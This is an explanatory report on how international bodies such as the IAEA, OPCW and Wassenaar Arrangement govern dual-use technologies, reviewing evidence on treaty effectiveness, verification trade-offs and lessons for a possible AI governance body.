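# International institutions for governing dual-use AI: what makes multilateral bodies effective

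## What is dual-use technology, and what can an international organisation do about it?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. Examples include uranium enrichment plants, industrial chemicals, laboratory viruses and computer chips. Since the 1940s, states have set up international bodies to spread the benefits of such technologies while limiting the harm, with mixed results. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants around the world, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Some governments and researchers now want an international body for artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the evidence on what such a body would need to work comes from the older ones.

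### Two meanings of "dual use"

The narrow meaning of "dual-use" comes from export control, the licensing of sensitive goods before they leave a country. European Union law applies the term to items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. An annex to the EU regulation lists these items, and EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*, gives the main categories, including nuclear materials, electronics, computers, lasers and avionics. Exporters need an authorisation to export a listed item.

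The broad meaning is more common in biology. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, contrasts definitions based on the item itself with definitions based on who uses it and for what. Her main example of the second kind is a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which described biological techniques that benefit people but that terrorists could misuse. A group at the University of Maryland also included accidents. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) also uses the broad meaning, referring to research with both beneficial and harmful potential.

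The broad sense covers even a kitchen knife, so anyone writing rules has to add a threshold. The US government did so in 2012 with the category "dual use research of concern". According to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, this covers only life-science research whose results someone could foreseeably and directly misapply to pose a significant threat. Even export law has moved partly away from the purely military test. The EU now requires authorisation for cybersurveillance exports likely to serve internal repression, which is more a matter of policing than of war.

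Four examples show how close the good and bad uses can lie.

Gas centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a subcontractor of URENCO, a European enrichment consortium, and took centrifuge know-how home to Pakistan's weapons programme. He then ran a smuggling network, which came to light in 2003 after the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*.

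In chemistry, the usual problem is the precursor, an ordinary compound that a chemist can turn into a weapon. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be converted into mustard gas in one reaction. During the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, UN investigators found evidence that both sides had illicitly bought precursors from Western countries.

Some dual-use items occur in nature. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government page, lists virus strains such as Ebola. Vaccine developers need the virus, and a weapons programme could grow it.

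*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that designs antibodies against an influenza surface protein. The same model could help someone make a virus bind more tightly to human cells. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer-drug design, describes an experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design model's scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents. The experiment is evidence that a user can easily redirect such a model, but nobody synthesised any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is untested. Unlike in the centrifuge case, nobody had to buy, ship or build anything.

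### The parts of an intergovernmental organisation

An intergovernmental organisation (IGO) is a standing body that states set up through an agreement, with members, decision rules and usually a secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out its work between meetings of the member states. *Codebook for Correlates of War 2 International Governmental Organizations Data Set* (Pevehouse and Nordstrom, 2003) uses a stricter definition to count IGOs, requiring at least three member states, a full meeting at least once every ten years, and a permanent secretariat with a headquarters. It lists 495 such organisations between 1816 and 2000.

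The IAEA is a good example because its founding agreement, the Statute, sets out each part in detail. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) contains the text. The Statute defines the Agency's mandate, meaning the tasks and powers a founding agreement gives an organisation. It took effect in 1957, after ratification by eighteen states, which had to include at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

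The International Atomic Energy Agency's authority depends on state consent. A state becomes a member only by depositing its own ratification or acceptance of the Agency's Statute, and it can leave by written notice. Under the Statute, the Agency checks the projects it assists and any other nuclear activities that the states concerned ask it to check, so membership alone does not open a country's reactors to inspectors. The duty to accept wider inspections comes from a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

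All IAEA members sit in its plenary, the General Conference, which meets every year, gives each state one vote and approves the budget. A smaller Board of Governors, with 35 seats, does most of the steering. The General Conference elects 22 of its members for regional balance. The outgoing Board fills the other seats, thirteen in practice, with the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced state in any region those ten leave out. Most Board decisions need only a simple majority, so no single state has a veto, though setting the size of the budget requires two thirds. States have argued over the seats since before the Agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), from the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, reports that twelve members belong to no regional group and therefore cannot sit on the Board.

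The Board, with the plenary's approval, appoints a Director General to head the secretariat for four years. Staff may not take instructions from any government. By December 2025 the Agency had 181 member states and about 2,500 staff, according to ABC 17 News. Members fund the Agency on a scale based on the UN's, and a state that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote.

### Lighter forms of cooperation

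States often settle for less than this, such as a treaty without an organisation. The Biological Weapons Convention legally binds its members, who meet to review it and can consult one another about suspected violations, but they never created an agency to carry it out. A three- or four-person support unit in the UN's Geneva offices does the administrative work.

Another is the informal arrangement. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define it as a high-level association of three or more states that meets repeatedly on the basis of shared expectations, without a treaty or secretariat. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members follow a common export policy for missile parts. Vabulas and Snidal counted 149 such groups and found that 32% dealt with security, compared with 4% of formal IGOs. They think states prefer informality in security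 because it protects their autonomy and secrets. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, and the count gives the IAEA the same weight as a minor discussion forum. Still, the figures weigh against the expectation that governments turn to a strong formal body whenever the stakes are high.

A summit has even less structure. Leaders or ministers meet and issue a statement, but no staff continue the work afterwards. Some summits become more lasting. The hosts of the 1975 meeting at Rambouillet, France, intended it as a single event, but it grew into the G7.

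The categories do not have sharp boundaries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has a secretariat in Vienna but no treaty. It is an IGO under the looser definition, and Pevehouse and Nordstrom apparently counted it as a full IGO, because the alphabetical list of organisations in their data ends with "Wassen".

### What such a body can do

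An international body for a dual-use technology can have up to six functions, and few bodies have all of them.

- It can assess the science, by gathering experts to establish what a technology can do and how serious the risks are. The UN's climate panel is the best-known case.
- It can set standards. The IAEA writes safety standards for nuclear work, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes them for aircraft, crews and airports.
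- It can verify, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether states keep their commitments. The IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection for nuclear material goes by the name of safeguards. Where safeguards apply, the Statute promises inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need.
- It can coordinate export controls. Members agree on a common list of sensitive goods and tell one another which licences they have refused.
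- It can share benefits, such as training, equipment or materials for peaceful use.
- It can respond to breaches, from a demand for correction up to the loss of membership rights.

Only some of this is regulation, if regulation means making rules for others' conduct, checking whether they comply and acting when they do not. Verification and the response to breaches count, but standards count only if states have to follow them or face consequences for ignoring them. Export-control groups are a partial case. They write the control list, but the state is the regulator because, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium points out, each exporting state turns the list into national law and makes every licensing decision itself.

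Scientific assessment and benefit-sharing are not regulation, but an international organisation can require states to accept regulation in exchange for benefits. For example, a state that wants the IAEA's help with a nuclear project must promise not to use that help for any military purpose and accept safeguards on the project.

Even strong international bodies have limited power to respond to breaches. If inspectors report a violation, the IAEA's Board must call on the state to correct it and must inform the UN Security Council. It can also cut off assistance and ask for materials back. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, stress that the Agency cannot go beyond such steps, and that sanctions and military action are left to the Security Council, where five states hold vetoes.

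### Four features to compare

Founders of a new body have to decide its membership, UN affiliation, legal mandate (how firmly its rules bind) and verification powers (what it may check). Six existing bodies combine these features in very different ways. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. The FATF doesn't govern any technology, but it is a useful comparison because it examines countries closely without being based on a treaty.

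| Body | Membership | UN affiliation | Legal mandate | Verification powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 181 states | Autonomous; reports to the General Assembly and Security Council | Treaty, plus safeguards agreements with states | Inspections and material accounting |
| OPCW | 193 states | Independent; cooperation agreement | Treaty | Routine and short-notice inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 states | Support unit in a UN office | Treaty, no organisation | None |
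| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states; a club | None | Political commitment | None; members exchange information |
| ICAO | 193 states | Specialised agency | Treaty; states may declare that they depart from a standard | Audits of national oversight |
| FATF | About 40 members; a club | None | No treaty; recommendations | Members evaluate one another; public lists of weak performers |

In this context, a club admits only states that meet a test of capability, policy or shared values. A specialised agency is an autonomous organisation tied to the UN by an agreement under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter.

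An international institution can be strong on one feature and weak on another. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding and has nearly universal membership, but no one verifies compliance. FATF has neither a treaty nor a UN link, yet its evaluators examine countries' laws and banks in detail. An AI body could likewise be strong on some features despite being weak on others. However, because existing institutions differ in so many ways at once, it is harder to tell which features cause which results.

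### AI, robots and borders

"Advanced AI" here mainly means frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the software agents that run on them. It also includes specialised models with dangerous abilities, such as some biological models. Training and running these systems takes compute, or computing power, which engineers measure in operations or chips. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for instance, singled out models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Compute interests would-be regulators because chips are physical goods and so are easier to track than a finished model, which is a file.

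Robotics concerns machines that sense their surroundings and act on the physical world with some independence, such as factory arms, delivery vehicles and drones. Advanced AI increasingly controls them, but robots also have motors, sensors and bodies that customs officers can find. Some drones already fall under export controls. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers both missiles and drones, and its members have agreed to refuse, in all but exceptional cases, to export any that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

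The case for an international body is that many AI risks cross borders. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than twenty countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration calling many of these risks "inherently international in nature". There are two main reasons to agree. The first is that a country with strict rules is still exposed to models released by laboratories elsewhere. Hanke and colleagues note that once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, they cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it. They also cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse.

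The second reason is competition. A government that restrains its own developers may lose ground to a rival without becoming safer, so each has a reason to wait for the others. This is a weaker argument for a worldwide organisation than it seems, because if only a few states host the leading developers and the chip industry, an agreement among them might cover most of the danger, at least until the capability spreads.

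## How can one tell whether an international organisation works?

International organisations publish figures on their own activity, such as how many inspections they carried out and how many standards they adopted. These figures measure output, meaning the rules, decisions and reports an organisation produces. Output matters less than outcome, which is a change in how governments or companies behave, and impact, which is a reduction in the danger itself. An IAEA inspection report, for example, is output. If a government closes a hidden plant because of the report, that is an outcome, and if fewer states end up with nuclear weapons, that is impact. An organisation is effective to the extent that it brings about the outcomes and impact its founders wanted, compared with what would have happened without it.

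Output is the easiest of these to count, and some research deliberately measures only output. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) studies "decision-making performance", defined as the extent to which organisations produce policy output. This is a good way to identify deadlocked bodies, but a body can adopt many decisions that no government follows. An effective body can also have little output, as when an inspectorate deters cheating and so has few violations to report.

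### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an organisation. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses this problem for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The ideal experiment would rerun history without the treaty and count the nuclear-armed states. The next best would assign membership to countries at random. Neither is possible, because history cannot be rerun and governments decide for themselves whether to join.

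Some governments never wanted nuclear weapons and gladly joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because membership brought help with civilian technology. Others had planned to build weapons but joined under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then stood in their way. In a few countries, a later government may have regretted joining but feared that leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but all three appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, and all three have a reason to claim that they never wanted any.

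States choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members before a treaty has had any effect. This is called the selection problem. Simple comparisons of the two groups have given unclear answers about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Of 13 quantitative studies that the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

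In 2016, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to make a fairer comparison between members and non-members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Treating each country in each year as a separate observation, they estimated how likely the country was to ratify the treaty, given its other characteristics, and then matched members with very similar non-members. According to CSIS, they put the chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, about a sixth as high.

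This is the best statistical evidence that the NPT worked. An unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding, but how much a government secretly wants the bomb is an obvious candidate. The data are also limited, because few countries have built nuclear weapons and historians disagree about when some programmes started and ended. Even if the estimate is right, it covers the effect of joining the treaty and everything that tends to come with membership, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the IAEA's inspectors.

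Selection doesn't prove that a treaty is useless, either. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to the political scientist Jana von Stein's work on selection bias, argues that a treaty can attract mostly willing states and still hold some of them to their promises later, when those promises have become inconvenient.

### High compliance with easy treaties

By the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists had noticed that states usually keep their treaty commitments, even though punishment for breaking them is rare. They attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or changes outside a government's control. They thought technical help, better ways of settling disputes and more transparency would improve compliance, with little need for sanctions.

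Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that governments usually comply with treaties but rejected the inference that enforcement matters little. Governments can keep compliance high by signing only treaties that they expect to keep. The paper compares this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

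Downs and colleagues propose measuring the "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, deeper agreed cuts give each side more to gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37%. The model is stylised, so only the direction of the result carries over to other fields. It implies that light enforcement may be enough for a shallow treaty but useless for a deep one.

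Depth is hard to measure because it requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing, or the earlier trend, and admit that both are crude. Depth is still useful for judging claims of success. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), a book on the nuclear regime, points to the NPT's near-universal membership and high compliance, although the treaty lacks many features that scholars expect of effective institutions. But the NPT was shallow for countries with no interest in the bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty works. The informative cases are the few countries that had a serious weapons option and gave it up.

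### Pooling the evidence on treaties

The broadest statistical test so far is a review published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman of the review team, summarises it for policymakers. The team searched for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries, found 224 studies, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Because the studies measured things as different as pollution and child labour, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its statistical uncertainty.

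Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Of four mechanisms for holding states to account in these less successful fields, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. The other three were complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Treaties also tended to do worse when more countries had negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text to get everyone's agreement. Effects were larger at signing than at ratification or entry into force, which may be a sign that the negotiations themselves influence governments.

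The result on oversight is discouraging for anyone designing an inspectorate, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Oversight under a human rights treaty often means a committee reading governments' reports about themselves, which is very different from inspectors measuring uranium. A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, so a small effect in a large sample can have a higher z-statistic than a large effect in a small one. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that researchers may not have studied some of the treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit.

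The good result for trade treaties may be partly spurious. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, used 94 statistical models from 16 studies to test whether membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), appeared to affect outcomes that it had little or no theoretical reason to affect. Membership had a "significant" effect on 34% of these outcomes, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. Rates of false positives were similarly high for a low-impact treaty on trade in endangered species. This is probably because countries that join such agreements differ from others in ways the models don't capture. The finding is a problem for the 2022 review, in which two of the largest intended effects were the GATT's apparent reduction of child labour and its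 easing of migration.

Selection also affects the finding on enforcement. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case penalties would accompany good results even if they did little to cause them. The finding fits the theory of Downs and colleagues, which adds some support, but it does not show that adding sanctions to a weak treaty would make the treaty work.

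### Formal rules and actual independence

A treaty can be sound while the organisation that runs it performs badly. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) studied 53 international organisations, using performance ratings from evaluations by five governments and a survey of the organisations' staff. Lall counted an organisation as performing well if it achieved its stated objectives, used money efficiently and responded to a wide range of interested parties.

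An international organisation's founding charter may explain little about how well it performs. The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization both work on food security and have almost every state as a member. Each has about 4,000 staff and an executive body made up of about a quarter of its members, elected for three-year terms. Yet when Lall averaged the British and Australian governments' ratings of fifty organisations, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest score and the Food and Agriculture Organization the fifth-lowest.

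Earlier critics often blamed international officials for chasing bigger budgets and more influence. Lall thinks member states are the larger problem. They set up an organisation to serve a common interest, but circumstances later change and each state is tempted to use it for national ends. An organisation therefore performs better if it can resist interference. Lall looks at whether its officials set the agenda, whether its governing body decides by majority so that no single state has a veto, and whether it has income from sources other than governments.

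A body can have this independence on paper but not in practice, because states can ignore the formal rules and no higher authority stops them. Lall expected performance to be strongly related to actual independence but only weakly related to formal independence, and he presents his statistics and a closer study of the two food organisations as support. He traces actual independence to two sources. One is close work with charities, companies or other organisations, which can lobby for the body and help to fund it. The other is technical complexity, since governments find it harder to interfere with policies whose effects they can't easily work out.

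On this argument, the IAEA's ban on staff taking instructions from governments does not guarantee its independence, although the technical nature of safeguards may protect the Agency. The evidence has limits for security bodies, though. The ratings come from governments that fund the organisations, and Lall's main examples are in food, health and development. His data also cover only one point in time, so some organisations may have gained their independence by performing well.

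### Twenty-two European arms agreements

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) comes closer to the security problem. It covers 22 legally binding agreements since the First World War in which rivals limited their non-nuclear forces. Lippert uses qualitative comparative analysis, which groups cases that share the same combination of conditions and checks whether they had the same outcome. This method suits sets of cases too small for ordinary statistics but too large for detailed histories.

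Lippert scored four conditions:

- delegation, meaning how far the parties handed the running of the agreement to another state or an international body
- national limits, such as a cap on a country's warships or tanks
- demilitarisation of a particular area, such as an island or border zone
- rivalry between great powers

He also scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based on how long it lasted, whether it was still in operation, and whether the parties went to war and why. Three groups of agreements illustrate the method.

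| Agreements | Delegation | National limits | Demilitarised area | Great-power rivalry | Success scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitsbergen, Åland, Lausanne, Montreux | Low or none | No | Yes | Yes | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| London naval treaties, Anglo-German naval treaty, INF Treaty, CFE Treaty | None | Yes | No | Yes | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Kosovo, Georgia, Minsk | High | No | Yes | Yes | 1, 1, 0 |

The second group contains interwar naval agreements and two treaties from the end of the Cold War, one on intermediate-range missiles (INF) and one on conventional forces in Europe (CFE). Subtracting each agreement's success score from 1 gives failure scores of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.6. These add up to 3 out of a possible 4, so the "consistency" of the combination they share, meaning how reliably it leads to failure, is 0.75. Failure scores for all 22 agreements add up to 6.8, so this combination covers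 3/6.8, or 44%, of the failure in the whole set.

Lippert concludes that limits on national forces tend to fail between great-power rivals when no outside body runs the agreement. All five agreements with delegation and no great-power rivalry succeeded. Yet no single condition was necessary for either success or failure. The first group in the table succeeded with little or no delegation, despite great-power rivalry. In the third group, the same four conditions led to two successes and one failure. Lippert suggests that Russia cared more about Ukraine, the subject of the Minsk agreements, than about Kosovo or Georgia, and the four conditions don't capture this.

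Lippert's outcome scores don't separate an agreement's effect from other causes. The settlements after the Second World War receive a full 1, although he thinks they succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. His method finds patterns among agreements but doesn't show what would have happened without them. He also left out non-proliferation treaties and export controls, so the results apply to dual-use bodies only by analogy. The analogy is closest for a deal in which rival powers cap their own capabilities.

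### What case studies add

Wasil and colleagues chose depth over numbers. They compared five security regimes: the IAEA, the START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. For each, they described its purpose, its core powers, its governance structure and at least one suspected breach. They then drew five lessons for AI agreements:

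- Verification is essential.
- Governing bodies try to balance regional representation with extra weight for technically advanced states.
- Agreements have to trade transparency against the protection of commercial and state secrets.
- Rules must adapt as technology changes.
- Sharing the benefits of a technology encourages states to take part.

Case studies can show how a mechanism works and refute claims that are too sweeping. The START treaties, for example, show that verification doesn't require an international organisation, because US and Russian inspectors checked each other's sites and a joint commission handled disputes. They also show how verification can break down. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits, but each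 then had much more difficulty confirming that the other was doing so.

Five cases chosen for their importance and relevance can't show how much any one feature contributes. All five are arrangements that states concluded, so the sample leaves out failed negotiations. The claim that verification is essential rests largely on comparing the nuclear and chemical bodies, which have inspectors, with the biological convention, which has none and under which the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme. But biological work is also harder to inspect, and inspectors might have missed the programme too. Inspectors did not prevent violations in the nuclear and chemical cases either. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Syria used chemical weapons despite the OPCW.

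The lesson on verification also seems to conflict with the pooled finding that oversight and transparency made no difference. Both could be right if evidence of cheating matters only when someone is willing to act on it. Verification would then be necessary for a demanding agreement but not sufficient. This reading is plausible, but none of these studies tests it directly.

### Design by purpose or design by power

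These disputes raise the question of where design features come from. In 2001 the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal proposed a theory of rational design, in which states shape institutions to fit the problem they face. They looked at five features: who may join, which issues the institution covers, how far it centralises tasks such as monitoring, who controls its decisions, and how flexible its rules are. For instance, they expected states to restrict membership and centralise more tasks when cheating is tempting, and to adopt more flexible rules when future conditions are uncertain. They also predicted that the states contributing most would have more control, which is consistent with the IAEA Board's seats for the most advanced nuclear states.

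Realists, who see world politics mainly as a contest of power, disagree. As Lall summarises their view, international institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and have no independent influence on how states behave. On this view, powerful governments allow inspections only while it suits them. Their interests shape both an institution's design and its results, so copying the design elsewhere would achieve little. The end of inspections under New START is easy to explain this way, but the large gap between the two food organisations is harder to explain, since almost the same states belong to both.

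The two theories imply opposite biases when comparing institutions. If states save strong enforcement for the hardest problems, institutions with strong enforcement will have disappointing records, much as intensive care units have high death rates, and a simple comparison with weaker institutions will underrate enforcement. If states accept strong enforcement only where they already plan to comply, the same comparison will overrate it. Both probably happen, and no one knows which has the larger effect.

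More data would help, but there are few international bodies for dual-use technology, and their features tend to occur together. The IAEA and the OPCW differ from the Wassenaar Arrangement in membership, UN affiliation, legal mandate and verification, so comparing them can't show which feature matters. Even if each of these four were a yes-or-no choice, there would be 16 combinations, more than there are major bodies to compare. Lippert compared 22 agreements on four conditions, but they covered only nine of the 16 combinations. His four failing or half-successful treaties between great powers all had national limits and lacked delegation, so they can't show which of the two caused the poor results. The only agreements that combined national limits, delegation and great-power rivalry were the settlements imposed after the two world wars, and only one of those succeeded.

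The other agreements around an institution also make its effectiveness harder to judge. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements*, a study of bilateral defence agreements, argues that an agreement's effectiveness depends on the network of agreements surrounding it. The IAEA, for example, works alongside military alliances that give some states less reason to want their own nuclear weapons.

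The most useful comparisons are between cases that differ in one feature and little else, such as an inspectorate before and after member states give it new powers. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because governments often grant new powers after a scandal, when they have also become more willing to act.

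## Why are some dual-use technologies easier to govern than others?

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles. They also discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons that year, but those talks produced no agreement, even though both sides thought an arms race in space could make war more likely. Since the governments and the year were the same, the technology may explain part of the difference.

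In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace differences in how easily dual-use technologies can be governed to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

### What inspectors need to see, and what else they see

How easily inspectors can tell military and civilian versions of a technology apart depends on what the two look like, whether manufacturers develop them in the same way, where they are deployed, and how fast one can be converted into the other. Battleships were easy to distinguish from cargo ships because they had heavy armour and large guns, and shipyards built them differently. Factory equipment is much harder to classify because many machines can make both weapons and civilian goods. After the First World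 War, Allied inspectors had to identify the machines meant for making weapons in a Germany with 7,000 factories, where one firm made artillery under the guise of railway work.

Integration is low for a technology with a few specialised uses, such as the long-range rocket, which launches either satellites or warheads. It is high for ships and aircraft, which have many military and civilian uses. Cheaper technologies tend to be more integrated. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but it has few civilian uses beyond avalanche control.

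Low distinguishability makes banned weapons hard to detect. If a weapons plant looks like a civilian plant, satellite pictures aren't enough and inspectors have to go inside. When integration is high, those inspectors learn about much more than the banned weapon. Inspectors checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones could also pick up trade secrets and learn how the country would produce other military drones in a war, whereas an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use IAEA inspections to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no security concern beyond the civil nuclear programme.

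When a technology has both problems, an agreement needs intrusive inspections that are too risky for states to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

### Twenty-four technologies

The study tests the theory on every type of weapon or weapon platform that states have used since the Industrial Revolution, a total of 24 technologies, from machine guns and airships to cyber weapons. Five of these changed scores over time and count as two episodes each, which makes 29 episodes. The table shows how many episodes fall in each category and how many of those produced an agreement.

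| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Expected prospects | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Best | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Modest, with limited inspections or none | 16 | 16, three of them imposed on defeated states |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Modest, with intrusive inspections | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Worst (the dead zone) | 5 | 1, without verification |

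Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same two researchers scored the technologies and judged the outcomes, already knowing what had happened. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although states may have had little interest in limiting them.

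The evidence is much stronger for distinguishability than for integration. All 18 episodes with distinguishable technology produced an agreement, compared with four of the 11 with indistinguishable technology. Among those 11, three of the six with low integration produced an agreement, compared with one of the five with high integration. The low-integration figure becomes three of four without early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, where other factors made arms control unattractive. The difference is in the expected direction but is based on only nine episodes.

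Technologies that changed over time provide better evidence. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet military had moved its missiles into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

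Space technology became harder to govern after the 1960s. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without provisions for verification, because American officials thought they could use their own intelligence to tell a weapon from a scientific satellite. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. The Soviets repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Armed forces and businesses had also come to depend on satellites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too much sensitive information. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

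### When a state refuses inspection

The idea that detecting cheating conflicts with protecting secrets comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), which uses a mathematical model of two rivals, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. In the model, a deal requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the watching state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal.

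Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 30 points compared with keeping the deal if it built a banned weapon undetected, and lose 20 if it were caught. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, cheating brings an average gain of 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 30 − 50*p*. This reaches zero at *p* = 0.6, so the state's rival needs at least a 60% chance of catching it. If the rival's satellites and spies provide only a 40% chance, cheating still brings an average gain of 10, so the rival won't sign without inspections.

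Now suppose that keeping the deal is worth 12 points to the rival, and that each extra 10 percentage points of detection also reveals military secrets worth 3 points to it in a war or arms race. Inspections that raise detection to 70% reveal secrets worth 9 points. That is less than 12, so the rival will keep the deal and the state can safely accept inspection. Any level of detection between 60% and 80% would work.

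If the secrets are worth 10 points per step instead of 3, even the minimum of 60% gives the rival secrets worth 20 points. The rival would then do better to break the deal and exploit what it learned. The state foresees this, so it refuses inspection even if it never meant to cheat.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed no secrets, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which is more realistic for missiles than for laboratory work.

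Iraq in the 1990s is an example of a state whose reasons for refusing inspections were at least partly innocent. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam himself, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

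The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can limit the secrets that inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections at home either. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were exaggerating the risk, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987. In the example above, the sensor would reduce the loss from each step from 10 points towards 3.

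Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could make the trade-off easier:

- better sensors, which let a state watch its rival from outside
- more open societies, which have fewer secrets to lose
- a third party that inspects both sides and reports only whether they comply

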